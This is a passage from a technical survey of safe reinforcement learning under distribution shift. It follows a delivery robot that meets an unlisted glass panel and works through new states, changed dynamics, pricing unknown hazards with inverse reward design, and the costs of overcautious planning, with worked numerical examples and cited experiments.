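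A separate category for new kinds of things is useful to a safety engineer because it prompts a check of what the state leaves out. Wibowo and colleagues have no such category, and treat a scene with glass as a state whose starting probability used to be zero. But they do separate the sensors from the world, which the older scheme cannot do because its five elements don't include observation. The older scheme therefore has to put noisy sensors in a category meant for something else.

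Neither scheme predicts how well a particular agent will cope. Wibowo and colleagues reanalysed published results from a driving simulator in which agents trained on highways were tested, without further learning, in new weather and on roads with roundabouts, narrow lanes and tunnels. All of these count as initial-state changes. The SVEA algorithm scored about 90 in training, 98 in the mildest new weather and 3.3 on the new roads. The training score was estimated from a published graph, and the scores measure return, not harm, but neither explains so large a drop. Because results can vary this much within one category, a claim that an agent is "robust to new initial states" means little unless it lists the states.

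The ranking of algorithms can also reverse between categories. Wibowo and colleagues tested two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, in grid worlds where agents kept learning after the change. DQN's success rate fell from 96% to 80% when obstacles began to move, and to 55% when its starting positions changed. PPO's fell from 73% to 46% with moving obstacles, and to 59% with changed starting positions. These are averages over five runs that varied a good deal.

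### How new states arise in an unchanged world

A new starting scene, such as the corridor with the panel, is the clearest case of a new state. But a robot can also reach a new state when nothing has changed since training.

Suppose a ceiling tile falls into the corridor on one trip in 5,000, both in training and after deployment. If training lasts 2,000 trips, there is a 67% chance that it never includes a fallen tile. At 200 trips a day, the deployed robot will meet one about every 25 days. All five factors are the same as in training, so there is no shift by the definition of Wibowo and colleagues, even if the robot never met a fallen tile in training. Haider and colleagues distinguish the situations an agent can encounter in training from those it has already explored. Longer training narrows the gap between the two, but it can't give the robot experience of a glass panel that the simulator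 cannot produce.

The robot's own behaviour can also take it into new states. An engineer might update the policy so that the robot cuts corners more tightly and starts driving over a strip of floor beside a stairwell that it used to avoid. Longer operation can have the same effect, since a robot that trained on single deliveries may end twelve hours of work with less battery charge than it ever had in training. Wibowo and colleagues don't count learning as a shift, but the stairwell is just as dangerous when learning leads the robot there.

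### How much new states can add to the cost

If the dynamics haven't changed in the states the agent trained on, the safety cost measured in training is still useful, and a short calculation shows how much new states can add to it.

Call a trip familiar if it never enters a new state. Write P(τ) for the probability of a complete trip τ in training, P′(τ) for its probability in deployment, and C(τ) for its cost. Suppose that costs are never negative and that no familiar trip is more likely in deployment than in training. Then the familiar trips contribute

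Σ P′(τ)C(τ) ≤ Σ P(τ)C(τ) ≤ training cost,

where both sums run over familiar trips only. Each of the other trips costs at most C_max, the largest possible cost of an episode, and together they have probability p_new. Adding the two parts gives

deployment cost ≤ training cost + p_new · C_max.

The robot with the glass panel meets the condition. It reaches the panel on 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of trips, and the cost of a trip is at most 1, so the bound is 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. The true worst case was 0.0725. The bound is 0.0025 higher because it still counts puddles that the panel now keeps the robot from reaching. The bound also holds if the builder sets the panel down during the trip, since that only makes familiar trips less likely.

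The condition fails for worn tyres. The robot meets no new states, so p_new is zero and the formula gives 0.05, but the true cost is 0.10 because familiar trips that end in the puddle have become twice as likely. A change of policy after training also breaks the condition, as does a wet season if wet floors are familiar but more common than before. Anyone who relies on the bound should first check that costs in familiar states still match the training record.

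The factor C_max is often large. If each unsafe step costs 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, C_max is 1,000. A one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a new state can then add 1 to the expected cost, which is twenty times the robot's budget of 0.05. To keep the addition below 0.05, p_new would have to be below one in 20,000. The bound also covers only the hazards included in C, so if C includes puddles but not glass, the bound does not cover glass.

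Estimating the other factor, p_new, requires observation. If 600 independent trips pass without a new state, p_new is below 0.005 with 95% confidence. This assumes that somebody could recognise a new state and that the coming weeks resemble those 600 trips, so the bound doesn't cover the building work if the count ended before the builders arrived.

### When the agent's state leaves the object out

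So far we have treated the panel as part of the true state, whether or not the robot detected it. But the robot acts on a representation of that state, which includes only what its sensors and software provide. With lidars like those in Safety Gym, the representation would have no variable for glass.

Decision theorists say that an agent is *unaware* of something, as opposed to uncertain about it, when its model has no variable for that thing. A robot that is uncertain whether a door is open has a probability for each possibility and can revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. It can't learn about glass this way if it is unaware of glass, because it has no probabilities about glass to revise.

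In such a robot's data, a new state looks like changed dynamics. The readings and the command to drive forward are the same as before, but the robot crashes on one short trip in twenty. Suppose h = 1 and someone has started recording broken panels at a cost of 1. An algorithm that re-estimates the dynamics will calculate a new average cost of 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.145 for the short route and set q = 0.05/0.145, or about 0.345.

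This meets the budget, but it is a poor solution. The robot takes the short route less often on the 95% of trips when the corridor is clear, and it still drives into the panel on about a third of the trips when one is there. If the robot could detect glass from its starting point, it would take the long route whenever a panel was present. It could then take the short route on 53% of the remaining trips and stay within the budget of 0.05 without breaking any panels. The robot can't achieve this with any amount of data about the old variables.

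When and where failures happen can lead an engineer to suspect a missing variable. If several crashes happen at one spot on one morning and then stop, they suggest that something the agent didn't observe stood there. Worn tyres are a less likely cause, because they wouldn't recover by themselves.

A camera may record reflections from the glass, but the network that processes its images may ignore them because reflections did not affect reward or cost in training.

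### Changed dynamics in simulated patients

Diabetes treatment is a good setting for studying changed dynamics separately from new states, because patients with the same readings can respond differently to the same dose. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) built a simulator of this treatment for *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Every five minutes their agent receives 14 quantities, such as the current glucose reading and the insulin still active in the body, and recommends an insulin dose and a meal size. It does not receive the patient's insulin sensitivity or absorption rates, which determine how far glucose falls after a dose.

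One study tested eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, including CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. For each algorithm, it trained nine policies, one for every combination of three age groups and three conditions: type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without a pump. Each policy trained on one virtual patient, then treated nine others with no further learning.

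Their main measure was time in range, the share of time for which glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. They also computed a risk index that penalises dangerous lows more heavily than highs. They give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of the safety standard. On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both thresholds on the training patients, but none of the seven met either on the unseen patients. Time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7% for CPO and from 85.3% to 75.2% for Lagrangian PPO. Across the seven, it fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points. The eighth algorithm, a relative of CPO called PCPO, had a time in range below 40% on both groups of patients.

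The test was severe because a policy that has treated only one patient has had little chance to learn how patients differ. Kwon and colleagues chose it because data on individual patients are scarce in practice. They also used one-day episodes in training but seven-day episodes in evaluation. The longer episodes can produce glucose histories that never occur in a one-day episode. These would be new states and may account for some of the loss, so even this experiment may not completely isolate changed dynamics.

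Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a component that checks the policy's actions before the patient receives them. The shield uses a forecasting model that combines several learned patterns of glucose change, weighted to fit each patient's recent history. The model forecasts glucose over the next two hours for every combination of the policy's preferred doses and possible meals. The shield makes an action less likely if the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180. The lower threshold is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, an action that passes the check keeps the patient above 70 for the forecast period with probability at least 1 − α.

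The implementation is less strict than the theorem. It lowers the probability of an action that fails the check but does not rule it out. It also stops using forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range led to repeated unnecessary corrections.

Results on the unseen patients still improved considerably in most cases:

| Condition | CPO, time in range with shield | Change | Lagrangian PPO, time in range with shield | Change |
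|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, pump | 85.5% | +4.7 | 85.6% | +8.1 |
| Type 2, pump | 95.1% | +13.5 | 93.0% | +14.2 |
| Type 2, no pump | 80.0% | +5.2 | 81.8% | +4.5 |

The shield did not always help. For type 2 patients without a pump, it raised time in range but made glucose more variable under Lagrangian PPO and two other algorithms. Time in range under PCPO stayed at 45% or less, because the shield mostly chooses among actions that the policy already favours. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse. Its large insulin corrections overshot, the resulting lows triggered extra meals, and glucose swung back and forth.

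The forecasting shield works because the patient's recent glucose readings contain evidence about the hidden parameters, and because the unsafe event is itself a glucose level, which the agent measures. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts. An unannounced meal resembles the glass panel because recent data give no sign of it until it takes effect.

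### What methods for changed dynamics rely on

One way to prepare for changed dynamics is to choose a policy that meets the budget under every version of the dynamics within some range. If the delivery robot's probability of sliding into the puddle could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.2, setting q = 0.25 keeps it within budget throughout that range. This *robust* approach needs no data from deployment, but the robot earns 3 per trip even when its tyres are new and it could earn 4. The approach also doesn't guarantee that the robot stays within budget if the true probability is outside the range.

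The alternative is to estimate the new dynamics during operation. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated robots that avoid obstacles while gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia vary from episode to episode. The method predicts the next position as a weighted sum of learned functions. The functions stay fixed, while the robot recalculates the weights from its recent movements. The policy also receives the weights, so it can respond to the new conditions without retraining.

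When the robot is near a hazard, a shield samples several actions and predicts where each would lead. It subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors from each action's predicted safety value, which in these tasks reflects factors such as distance from an obstacle. It then selects among the actions that still look safe, or takes the least unsafe one if none do. The physical parameters ranged from 0.3 to 1.7 in training, and from either 0.15 to 0.3 or 1.7 to 2.5 in the test, which also had more obstacles. Across four tasks, the method combined high return with few violations more consistently than six existing algorithms, even though those algorithms received the true parameter values as input and this one had to infer them.

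The accompanying theorem is weaker than these results. It limits the long-run share of unsafe steps to δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin and ε, a number between 0 and 1, allows for failures to find a safe action. The experiments used δ = 0.02, so even with ε = 0 the limit is 20 unsafe steps per 1,000.

Neither approach gives much reason for confidence about the glass panel. A range of friction values doesn't include a solid sheet across the corridor. The adaptive shield computes safety from features of the robot and its surroundings that the designer chose in advance, so it won't compute the distance to a panel that is missing from those features. Recent movements don't help either, because the robot rolls exactly as the model predicts until it touches the glass, so the prediction errors stay small and the safety margin stays narrow. The test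 with extra obstacles increased the number of hazards but didn't include one that the shield cannot measure.

Some unlisted objects are easier to handle. If somebody leaves a heavy box on top of the delivery robot, the added mass affects every acceleration and stop, so the robot can usually detect the change before anything goes wrong, which it cannot do with the panel. A method that adapts to changed dynamics therefore has a fair chance of coping with the box even though nobody listed it. Shakerimov, Alizadeh and Varol (2023) tested policies under a similar change, using a real pendulum with an extra weight that their simulator did not model. Wibowo and colleagues include this experiment in their classification.

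### Cases that fit neither description well

Whether an unfamiliar floor friction is a new state or changed dynamics depends on what the designer includes in the state, since the physics is the same either way. If the state includes friction, an icy floor is a new state, and the rule that maps state and action to the next state hasn't changed. If it doesn't, the same position and command now have a different outcome, so the dynamics have changed. Kwon and colleagues model this situation with a constrained hidden-parameter Markov decision process, in which the dynamics depend on a quantity that the agent has to infer.

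The practical questions are whether training covered the hidden parameter's value and whether the robot can identify that value safely. If training included floors this slippery, the robot only has to recognise which floor it is on; otherwise it also has to extrapolate. One could also describe the glass panel as a hidden parameter, with the values "present" and "absent", but the robot would learn the value by colliding with the panel.

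Hazards that move raise the same difficulty. Wibowo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hickman, Lu and Prince (2025) trained an agent on recorded data, then moved between 2 and 10 of the 15 unsafe grid cells. Wibowo and colleagues call this an initial-state change because the cells are part of the scene. If the agent's state is only its position, the same change appears as a new cost in a familiar place. The agent in this experiment updated its cost model when it entered a hazard, which is tolerable only when the harm is minor.

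Wibowo and colleagues give an example in which two changes hide each other. At first, an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" at the start of 70% of episodes in both periods, so a monitor that checks only the starting images can't detect either change. Once the agent moves, the image shifts in the wrong direction.

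Here the agent has visited both sides of the room before, and the physics hasn't changed. But in the agent's data, the same image and command now lead to an unexpected next image, as they would if the dynamics had changed. Re-estimating friction wouldn't help. A technician can tell a camera fault from changed dynamics by commanding a small movement in a safe place and comparing the camera images with a second measurement, such as wheel rotation. If the wheel rotation matches the command and the images don't, the camera is more likely at fault. The bound on the cost of new states doesn't apply here, because the policy chooses its actions from the images and will now act differently in familiar places.

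**Gaps in recorded data.** When an agent learns from a fixed set of records, its policy may favour actions that the people or programs that produced the records seldom took. Wibowo and colleagues don't count this as a shift, because the robot works in the same building that the records cover. Even so, any place in the building that is missing from the records is a new state for the learner.

Suppose that staff once drove the delivery robot by remote control and left records of 10,000 trips, only 20 of them on the short route. If the true chance of a puddle there is 0.1, there is a 12% chance that all 20 trips were dry. In that case, a learner that treats the recorded frequency as the true chance would conclude that the short route has no risk, always take it, and run at twice its budget. Twenty dry trips show only, at 95% confidence, that the chance of a puddle is below about 0.14. If the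 chance were that high, the robot could take the short route on at most 36% of trips and stay within its budget.

The first puddles after deployment might then look like changed dynamics because the learner's model predicted none, even though the model was wrong from the start. Wibowo and colleagues also distinguish errors in a learned model from changes in the environment. To tell which has happened, an engineer can count the records that contain the states and actions the new policy uses. If there are thousands and they differ from current experience, the environment has probably changed. If there are only 20, they are too few to establish what was normal, even though the data cover 10,000 trips in total.

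## Deciding what an object nobody listed should cost

A sensor that detects glass would let the delivery robot tell that a panel stands across the short route, but to choose between driving on and turning back, the robot would also need to know how bad it is to break the panel. A CMDP needs a cost for every state and action, including those nobody thought about, such as driving through glass.

### Numbers that mean nothing

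When a designer writes the cost function by hand, anything left off the list costs zero, like the vase in Safety Gym. Designers can instead train a model to predict cost from examples. The model will output a cost for any object, but for an unseen one that cost may be unrelated to harm. Suppose the model computes cost as w₁ × wetness + w₂ × shininess, and every surface in the training corridor was matt, with a shininess of 0. The data determine w₁, but every value of w₂ fits equally well, so w₂ stays roughly where it was randomly initialised. If w₂ is 3, the model assigns a cost of 3 to a dry glass panel with a shininess of 1. If w₂ is −0.8, hitting the panel lowers the robot's total cost.

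*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that scores terrain using a classifier trained only on grass and dirt. When the robot reaches lava, the classifier outputs a meaningless label, which leads to an arbitrary reward, and the robot may drive in. More training on grass and dirt wouldn't help. *GIFT* (2026), which studies how robots learn rewards from people, notes that a learned reward can give new states arbitrary or misleading values even when training has recovered the person's preference correctly.

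### Free, forbidden or uncertain

The designer can give unknown objects no penalty, forbid them, or keep several hypotheses about their penalty and plan using all of them. Suppose a robot on a grid can reach its goal by a short path of 3 steps, 2 of which cross cells of an unknown kind, or by a familiar detour of 8 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1. Each unknown cell adds 0, −1 or −5 to that, with equal probability, and both cells add the same amount because they are of the same kind.

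| Value given to an unknown cell | Short path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free: 0 | −3 | −8 | Short path |
| Forbidden | Not allowed | −8 | Detour |
| Average of the hypotheses: −2 | −7 | −8 | Short path |
| Worst hypothesis: −5 | −13 | −8 | Detour |

The short path scores 5 more than the detour if the cells are harmless, 3 more if they are worth −1, and 5 less if they are worth −5. Planning for the worst therefore gives up 1 point on average to ensure that the robot never scores below −8. Forbidding the cells leads to the same choice here. If the detour were longer than 13 steps, however, the cautious planner would take the short path, while a robot banned from the cells would take a detour of any length, or stand still if there were none.

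A planner that averages over the hypotheses also becomes cautious if the worst one is bad enough. Replacing −5 with −500 lowers the average value of the short path to −337. Including a catastrophe among the hypotheses therefore matters more than whether the planner uses the average or the worst case.

The same idea works with a budget. If a broken panel costs c instead of 1, the delivery robot's expected cost per trip becomes 0.0475 + 0.025hc, where h is still the probability that it breaks a panel it reaches. Suppose c could be 0, 1 or 10. To stay within its budget of 0.05 for all three values, the robot may break at most one in a hundred of the panels it reaches, instead of the one in ten allowed when c is 1.

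*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) extends its safety theory to costs that the agent has to learn, using a cost model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are because of limited data. The extension assumes that these uncertainty estimates are calibrated, meaning roughly that the true cost lies within the stated margin of error. That assumption is hardest to check for an object unlike anything in the data.

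### Reading the stated reward as evidence

Hypotheses like these can come from the reward function the designer wrote, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the designer's true standards, in the *training* environment, so the stated reward is weak evidence about anything that environment lacked. Their method has a single reward, with harm as a negative weight, but the reasoning also applies to a separate cost.

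1. Describe each trajectory by a list of features φ, such as the number of cells of each terrain that it crosses. Its reward is the weighted sum w · φ. The weights that the designer wrote down are the *proxy*, and the true weights are unknown.
2. Plan in the training environment with the proxy, and record the average features φ̃ of the resulting behaviour.
3. Take a candidate w for the true weights and calculate how good this behaviour is by its standard, w · φ̃.
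4. Calculate how likely a designer with true weights w would be to write this proxy: P(proxy | w) = exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w). Z(w) is the total of the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, and β expresses how reliably designers choose well.
5. Multiply by the prior probability of w, and rescale so that the probabilities of all candidates add up to 1.
6. Draw a sample of weights from this distribution, and plan a trajectory that does well even under the worst of them.

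Suppose the training map has a 3-step path that crosses 2 cells of grass and a 5-step path along dirt, with each step worth −1. The designer's proxy sends the robot along the dirt. The true value of a grass cell is either 0 or −2, with equal prior probability. For simplicity, the designer could have written only two proxies, one leading to each path. If grass is worth 0, the dirt path is worth −5 and the grass path −3, so with β = 1 a designer would write the dirt-path proxy with probability e⁻⁵/(e⁻⁵ + e⁻³), or 0.12. If grass is worth −2, the grass path is worth −7 and the probability of writing the dirt-path proxy rises to 0.88. The robot therefore assigns probability 0.88 to grass being worth −2. With β = 3, that probability exceeds 0.99.

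Lava also has two candidate weights, 0 and −5. No path in the training map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero for the behaviour under every proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of both w · φ̃ and Z(w), and both candidates keep the probability they started with, even though the robot is now fairly sure about grass.

This would be true even if the designer had explicitly given lava a weight of 0, because that weight made no difference to behaviour in training. The method ignores the 0, which is right if it was an oversight but discards useful information if the designer chose it deliberately.

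If the weights are independent under the prior, the penalty for an unlisted object comes entirely from the prior. In the example, a prior in which nothing is worse than −1 lets the robot break a glass panel to save two steps, even when it plans for the worst. The designer must still decide how bad an unknown thing could be, although choosing one range for all unknown things is easier than listing them.

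Exact calculation is rarely possible because computing Z(w) requires solving a planning problem for every proxy the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first replaces the full set of proxies with a random sample. The second uses the normalising constant from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behaviour. In effect, it treats the behaviour that the proxy produces in training as β observed demonstrations.

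### Lava in the test and none in training

They tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid world with four kinds of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared the method with a robot that took the proxy literally, measuring the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

| Version | What the robot observes | How lava misleads a literal planner |
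|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | The proxy's weight on lava never mattered in training |
| Reward hacking | Three indicators from each of two sensors, which always agree in training | One sensor reads lava as grass, the other as target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, none of them a lava indicator | A reward predictor fitted to 1,000 examples of the safe terrains has to extrapolate |
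| Classifier | The output of a classifier for dirt, grass and target | The classifier has to give lava one of the three labels |

In the first two versions, the proxy was chosen at random. In the other two, it gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass.

Inverse reward design with worst-case planning substantially outperformed the robot that took its reward function literally. In the version with raw observations, which matters most for unlisted hazards, the robot had no variable for lava, yet it did about as well as in the simpler versions. Lava produced unusual combinations of the 50 numbers the robot observed. Some reward functions that fitted the training behaviour gave those combinations a low value, so the worst-case planner avoided lava.

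The classifier version was much harder for every method. A classifier with three labels discards the evidence that a cell is unusual, and one mistake can be enough to mislead the agent. If a map had ten lava cells and the classifier independently labelled each as a target with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one false target would be 65%. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about new objects should therefore apply that caution to the sensor readings, before software sorts them into known categories.

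The experiment could not penalise excessive caution, because every unknown cell was bad and a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. It also did not use rewards written by people. The method assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it would probably fail if the robot observed terrain only as red, green and blue values.

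They name repeated planning as the bottleneck for larger problems. *Mavrl* (2026) offers a more scalable way to infer rewards and their uncertainty from several kinds of human feedback. In an interview with Filan (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that the inference methods of the time could not track uncertainty about goals well enough for truly advanced systems, though he expected it to be useful in nearer-term ones.

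### Planning with several hypotheses

Worst-case planning involves choices that can reverse the result, such as whether to take the worst case over the whole path or at each step. Suppose a path has 3 steps, each worth −1, and crosses one cell of glass and one of cardboard. Either the glass is worth −5 and the cardboard 0, or the other way round. The worst case over the whole path is −8. Taking the worst value separately at each step gives −13, although the total is −8 under both hypotheses.

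The step-by-step version was nonetheless substantially more robust in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest this is because the robot plans with a limited sample of hypotheses. If each sampled hypothesis has a 10% chance of rating a given object as dangerous, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 will do so. But if there are three unknown objects, rated independently, the chance that at least one of the 50 hypotheses rates all three as dangerous is only about 5%.

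The robot's choice also depends on where each hypothesis sets its zero point. In the grid example, the short path is worth −3 and the detour −8 if the cells are harmless, and −13 and −8 if they are dangerous. Adding 10 to both values in the dangerous case doesn't change which path is better there, or by how much. But the worst value for the short path rises from −13 to −3 while the detour's stays at −8, so the robot switches from the detour to the short path. The hypotheses therefore need a common reference point. Setting the starting state to zero under every hypothesis makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Setting the average behaviour from training to zero makes it fall back on that behaviour, which worked best in Lavaland, where a familiar kind of path was usually still available. A separate cost mostly avoids this problem, since a cost of zero already means "no harm".

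Some planners instead subtract a penalty for variance. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) compared this with using the worst case over a set of samples, on a 12-by-12 grid. Subtracting the variance of each state's reward, multiplied by 1, gave the best combination of high reward and low uncertainty. The alternatives tested were a multiplier of 100 and the worst case over 10 or 100 samples.

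That result may not hold at other reward scales. The values 0, −1 and −5 have a variance of about 4.7, so a multiplier of 1 makes the short path worth about −16.3. The robot would then prefer a detour of 16 steps, even though the short path is worth −13 at worst. With a multiplier of 100, it would accept a detour of 940 steps. Liampas points out that an agent with an extreme penalty might even choose a certainly harmful action over a good one with an uncertain result.

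Planning with many reward functions during operation also takes computing time. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (2021) avoids this by choosing one cautious set of terrain weights at the end of training. These weights steer the robot away from terrain whose value is very uncertain.

### Lowering values away from demonstrations

Another approach makes unfamiliar states less attractive directly, without using the hypotheses. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents one such algorithm, SafeQIL. It learns from people who perform the task safely and from its own trial and error. It observes the task reward but never the cost.

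A second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability p that a state belongs to the demonstrations. Where p is high, SafeQIL learns almost as an ordinary algorithm would. Where p is low, it mostly replaces the task reward with the penalty log p, which is −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −4.6 at p = 0.01. It also lowers the state's *Q-values*, the estimated long-run rewards of its actions, wherever they exceed the estimate for the closest demonstrated state. This makes the agent less likely to enter states that no demonstrator visited in pursuit of a large expected reward, but it still benefits from returning to demonstrated states.

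Papadopoulos and Vouros trained SafeQIL with 40 human demonstrations on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. SAC, the ordinary algorithm SafeQIL builds on, had no constraint. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Task | Cost, SAC | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, SAC | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 49.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle | 392.2 | 29.3 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
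| Button | 299.3 | 70.1 | 19.5 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push | 245.4 | 57.2 | 1.5 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced cost by 30% to 92%, but its reward was 54% lower than SAC's on the Circle task, 81% lower on the Goal task, and negative on the other two. The human demonstrators had no cost on any task and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. The Button result is also uncertain, since the standard deviation of the cost across runs, 73, was larger than the average.

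The methods compared with SafeQIL had similar problems. VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint from the demonstrations, had lower costs on three tasks, but its reward fell to −14.1 on Button and −9.1 on Push. On Goal, VICRL was less safe than SAC.

On the Goal task, removing SafeQIL's penalty for unfamiliar states raised the cost from 34.2 to 45.0. Removing the updates that teach it the value of the demonstrated actions lowered the cost to 8.4, but the reward also fell to −3.7, because the agent avoided risk and did little else. Removing the cap on Q-values lowered the average cost slightly, to 29.0, but made it vary about five times as much between runs, so the argument for the cap is that it makes results more consistent. Adding demonstrations generally made results worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's style drifted between sessions, which gave the algorithm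 conflicting examples.

These experiments give little evidence of how the method would handle a glass panel. The unfamiliar states were ones the agent visited during training but the demonstrators did not, so the discriminator could learn to recognise them. If glass first appears after deployment, the discriminator has to extrapolate, just as a learned cost model does. Papadopoulos and Vouros list poor calibration in such regions as a limitation of the method.

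### Whether caution stops useful work

A robot that avoids everything new also avoids new things that are harmless or good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. In the extreme form, which Liampas calls *blindness to success*, the agent ignores its goal and stays in states it rates as safe. Longer trips make the problem worse. If a corridor has 20 sections and each has a 2% chance of containing an unfamiliar object, the robot will meet one on about a third of its trips. If it turns back every time, it fails to deliver the parcels on those trips, some of which may be urgent medicine. It also gains no experience that would make it less cautious.

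One reply is to measure only the novelty that matters to the task, so that a new poster on the wall doesn't count. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) provides some evidence from a different field, in which a language model writes several answers and a reward model picks the best. Penalising unfamiliar answers worked when the algorithm used the reward model's own features to measure familiarity, and worked far worse when it used those of a random network. For walking robots, *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026) reports that uncertainty tracked errors in predicted footholds more closely when the estimate included the commanded speed as well as the terrain. A robot with such an estimate could slow down on strange ground instead of refusing to cross it. But the features may leave out what makes a new object dangerous, as the delivery robot's features did with glass.

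A robot can also infer what people value from the state in which it finds a room, using an algorithm described in an article on the robotics site Robohub. An intact vase in a room people walk through suggests somebody took care to avoid it. Dust on the vase is not evidence either way about whether people want dust, since it settles without effort. By the same reasoning, a panel that has stood unbroken in a busy corridor for a week is probably worth protecting, though the evidence is much weaker for a panel that arrived ten minutes ago.

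A robot's caution can also be temporary if someone answers its questions. In Liampas's simulations, the cautious planner lost a lot of reward while it was unsure of the true weights, but almost none once the answers had resolved that uncertainty. Even when new features appeared with each batch of maps, the method reached the best performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. The answers came from a program that knew the true reward, so learning from people would probably be slower.

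None of these replies removes the drawbacks of caution, and how much caution is justified depends on the possible harm. Planning for the worst case makes sense when an object could plausibly lead to a catastrophe, because an abandoned delivery can be repeated. When the harm would be only scuffed paint or crushed cardboard, it is better to plan for the average case.

### How a wrong price shows

| Mistake | What the robot does | What the records show |
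|---|---|---|
| Unknown objects are free | Drives through them at normal speed | Cost within budget, while staff report damage |
| Unknown objects are forbidden | Turns back or makes huge detours, for a poster as much as for glass | Cost near zero, unused budget, abandoned trips |
| A learned number taken at face value | Avoids one harmless object and hits a fragile one, and may do the reverse after retraining | Predicted costs outside the range seen in training, sometimes negative |
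| Averaging when the worst case matters | Takes the same gamble each time for a small saving | Many harmless contacts and an occasional very expensive one |
| Hypotheses that are all too mild | Drives through despite a worst-case planner | Nearly the same predicted cost under every hypothesis |

Overall averages can hide all of these. The delivery robot reaches the glass panel on 2.5% of its trips, so even if it gave up every time, it would complete 97.5% of its deliveries. The engineer has to look separately at the trips with unfamiliar objects and count both the damage and the failed deliveries.

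## Varying the training environments and testing on unseen ones

The delivery robot's designer can put more variety into the simulator, so that fewer scenes in the real building are new to the robot. The designer can also keep some scenes out of training and test the robot on them. These *held-out environments* give the most direct evidence of how the robot behaves in places it hasn't practised in, though the strength of that evidence depends on what is new about them.

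### Building a varied training set

The easiest way to add variety is to rearrange the objects in an environment, as Safety-Gymnasium does, but the number of layouts also matters. Suppose 1% of corridor layouts have a blind corner right beside a puddle. A training set of 10 layouts has a 10% chance of including such a corner. The chance rises to 39% with 50 layouts and 87% with 200.

*Procedural generation* uses a program to build whole scenes from a few settings, such as corridor width, number of doors and lighting. Six settings with ten values each give a million scenes, but none of them will contain glass if glass isn't in the generator's catalogue.

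Most of those scenes teach the agent little once it has mastered the ordinary ones, so some researchers choose training scenes according to what the agent still needs to learn. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) addresses methods that train an agent on varied configurations so that it copes with unfamiliar ones. Earlier methods had guarantees that applied only if training converged. The paper's algorithm provably converges when the choice of environments and the agent's learning form a zero-sum game, in which one side gains what the other loses. The method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), a second learning program acts as a teacher, using a description of the agent's current policy to generate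 environments suited to that stage of learning. To limit how much the agent must be run, the teacher learns partly from synthetic records of how agents learn.

These methods aim to improve performance in general. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for harm directly when they train robot policies under a CMDP. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes their approach as combining this training with tests for what counts as unsafe, costs based on those tests, deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour, and evaluation in several kinds of scene.

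Adding dangerous scenes also changes what the budget means, because the expected cost in training is an average over the training scenes. Suppose the budget is 0.05 per trip, the designer has added glass panels to the simulator and to the cost function, and a policy has an expected cost of 0.04 on a trip through a clear corridor and 0.2 on a trip with a panel. If panels appear on half the training trips, the average is 0.12, which is over the budget, so a Lagrangian algorithm keeps raising the multiplier. In the building, where panels appear on 5% of trips, the same policy would average 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.048, which is within the budget. The designer can correct for this by multiplying the cost of each clear trip by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and the cost of each panel trip by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. If nobody knows how often panels will appear, a separate budget for panel scenes is simpler.

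### Training near the edge of safe behaviour

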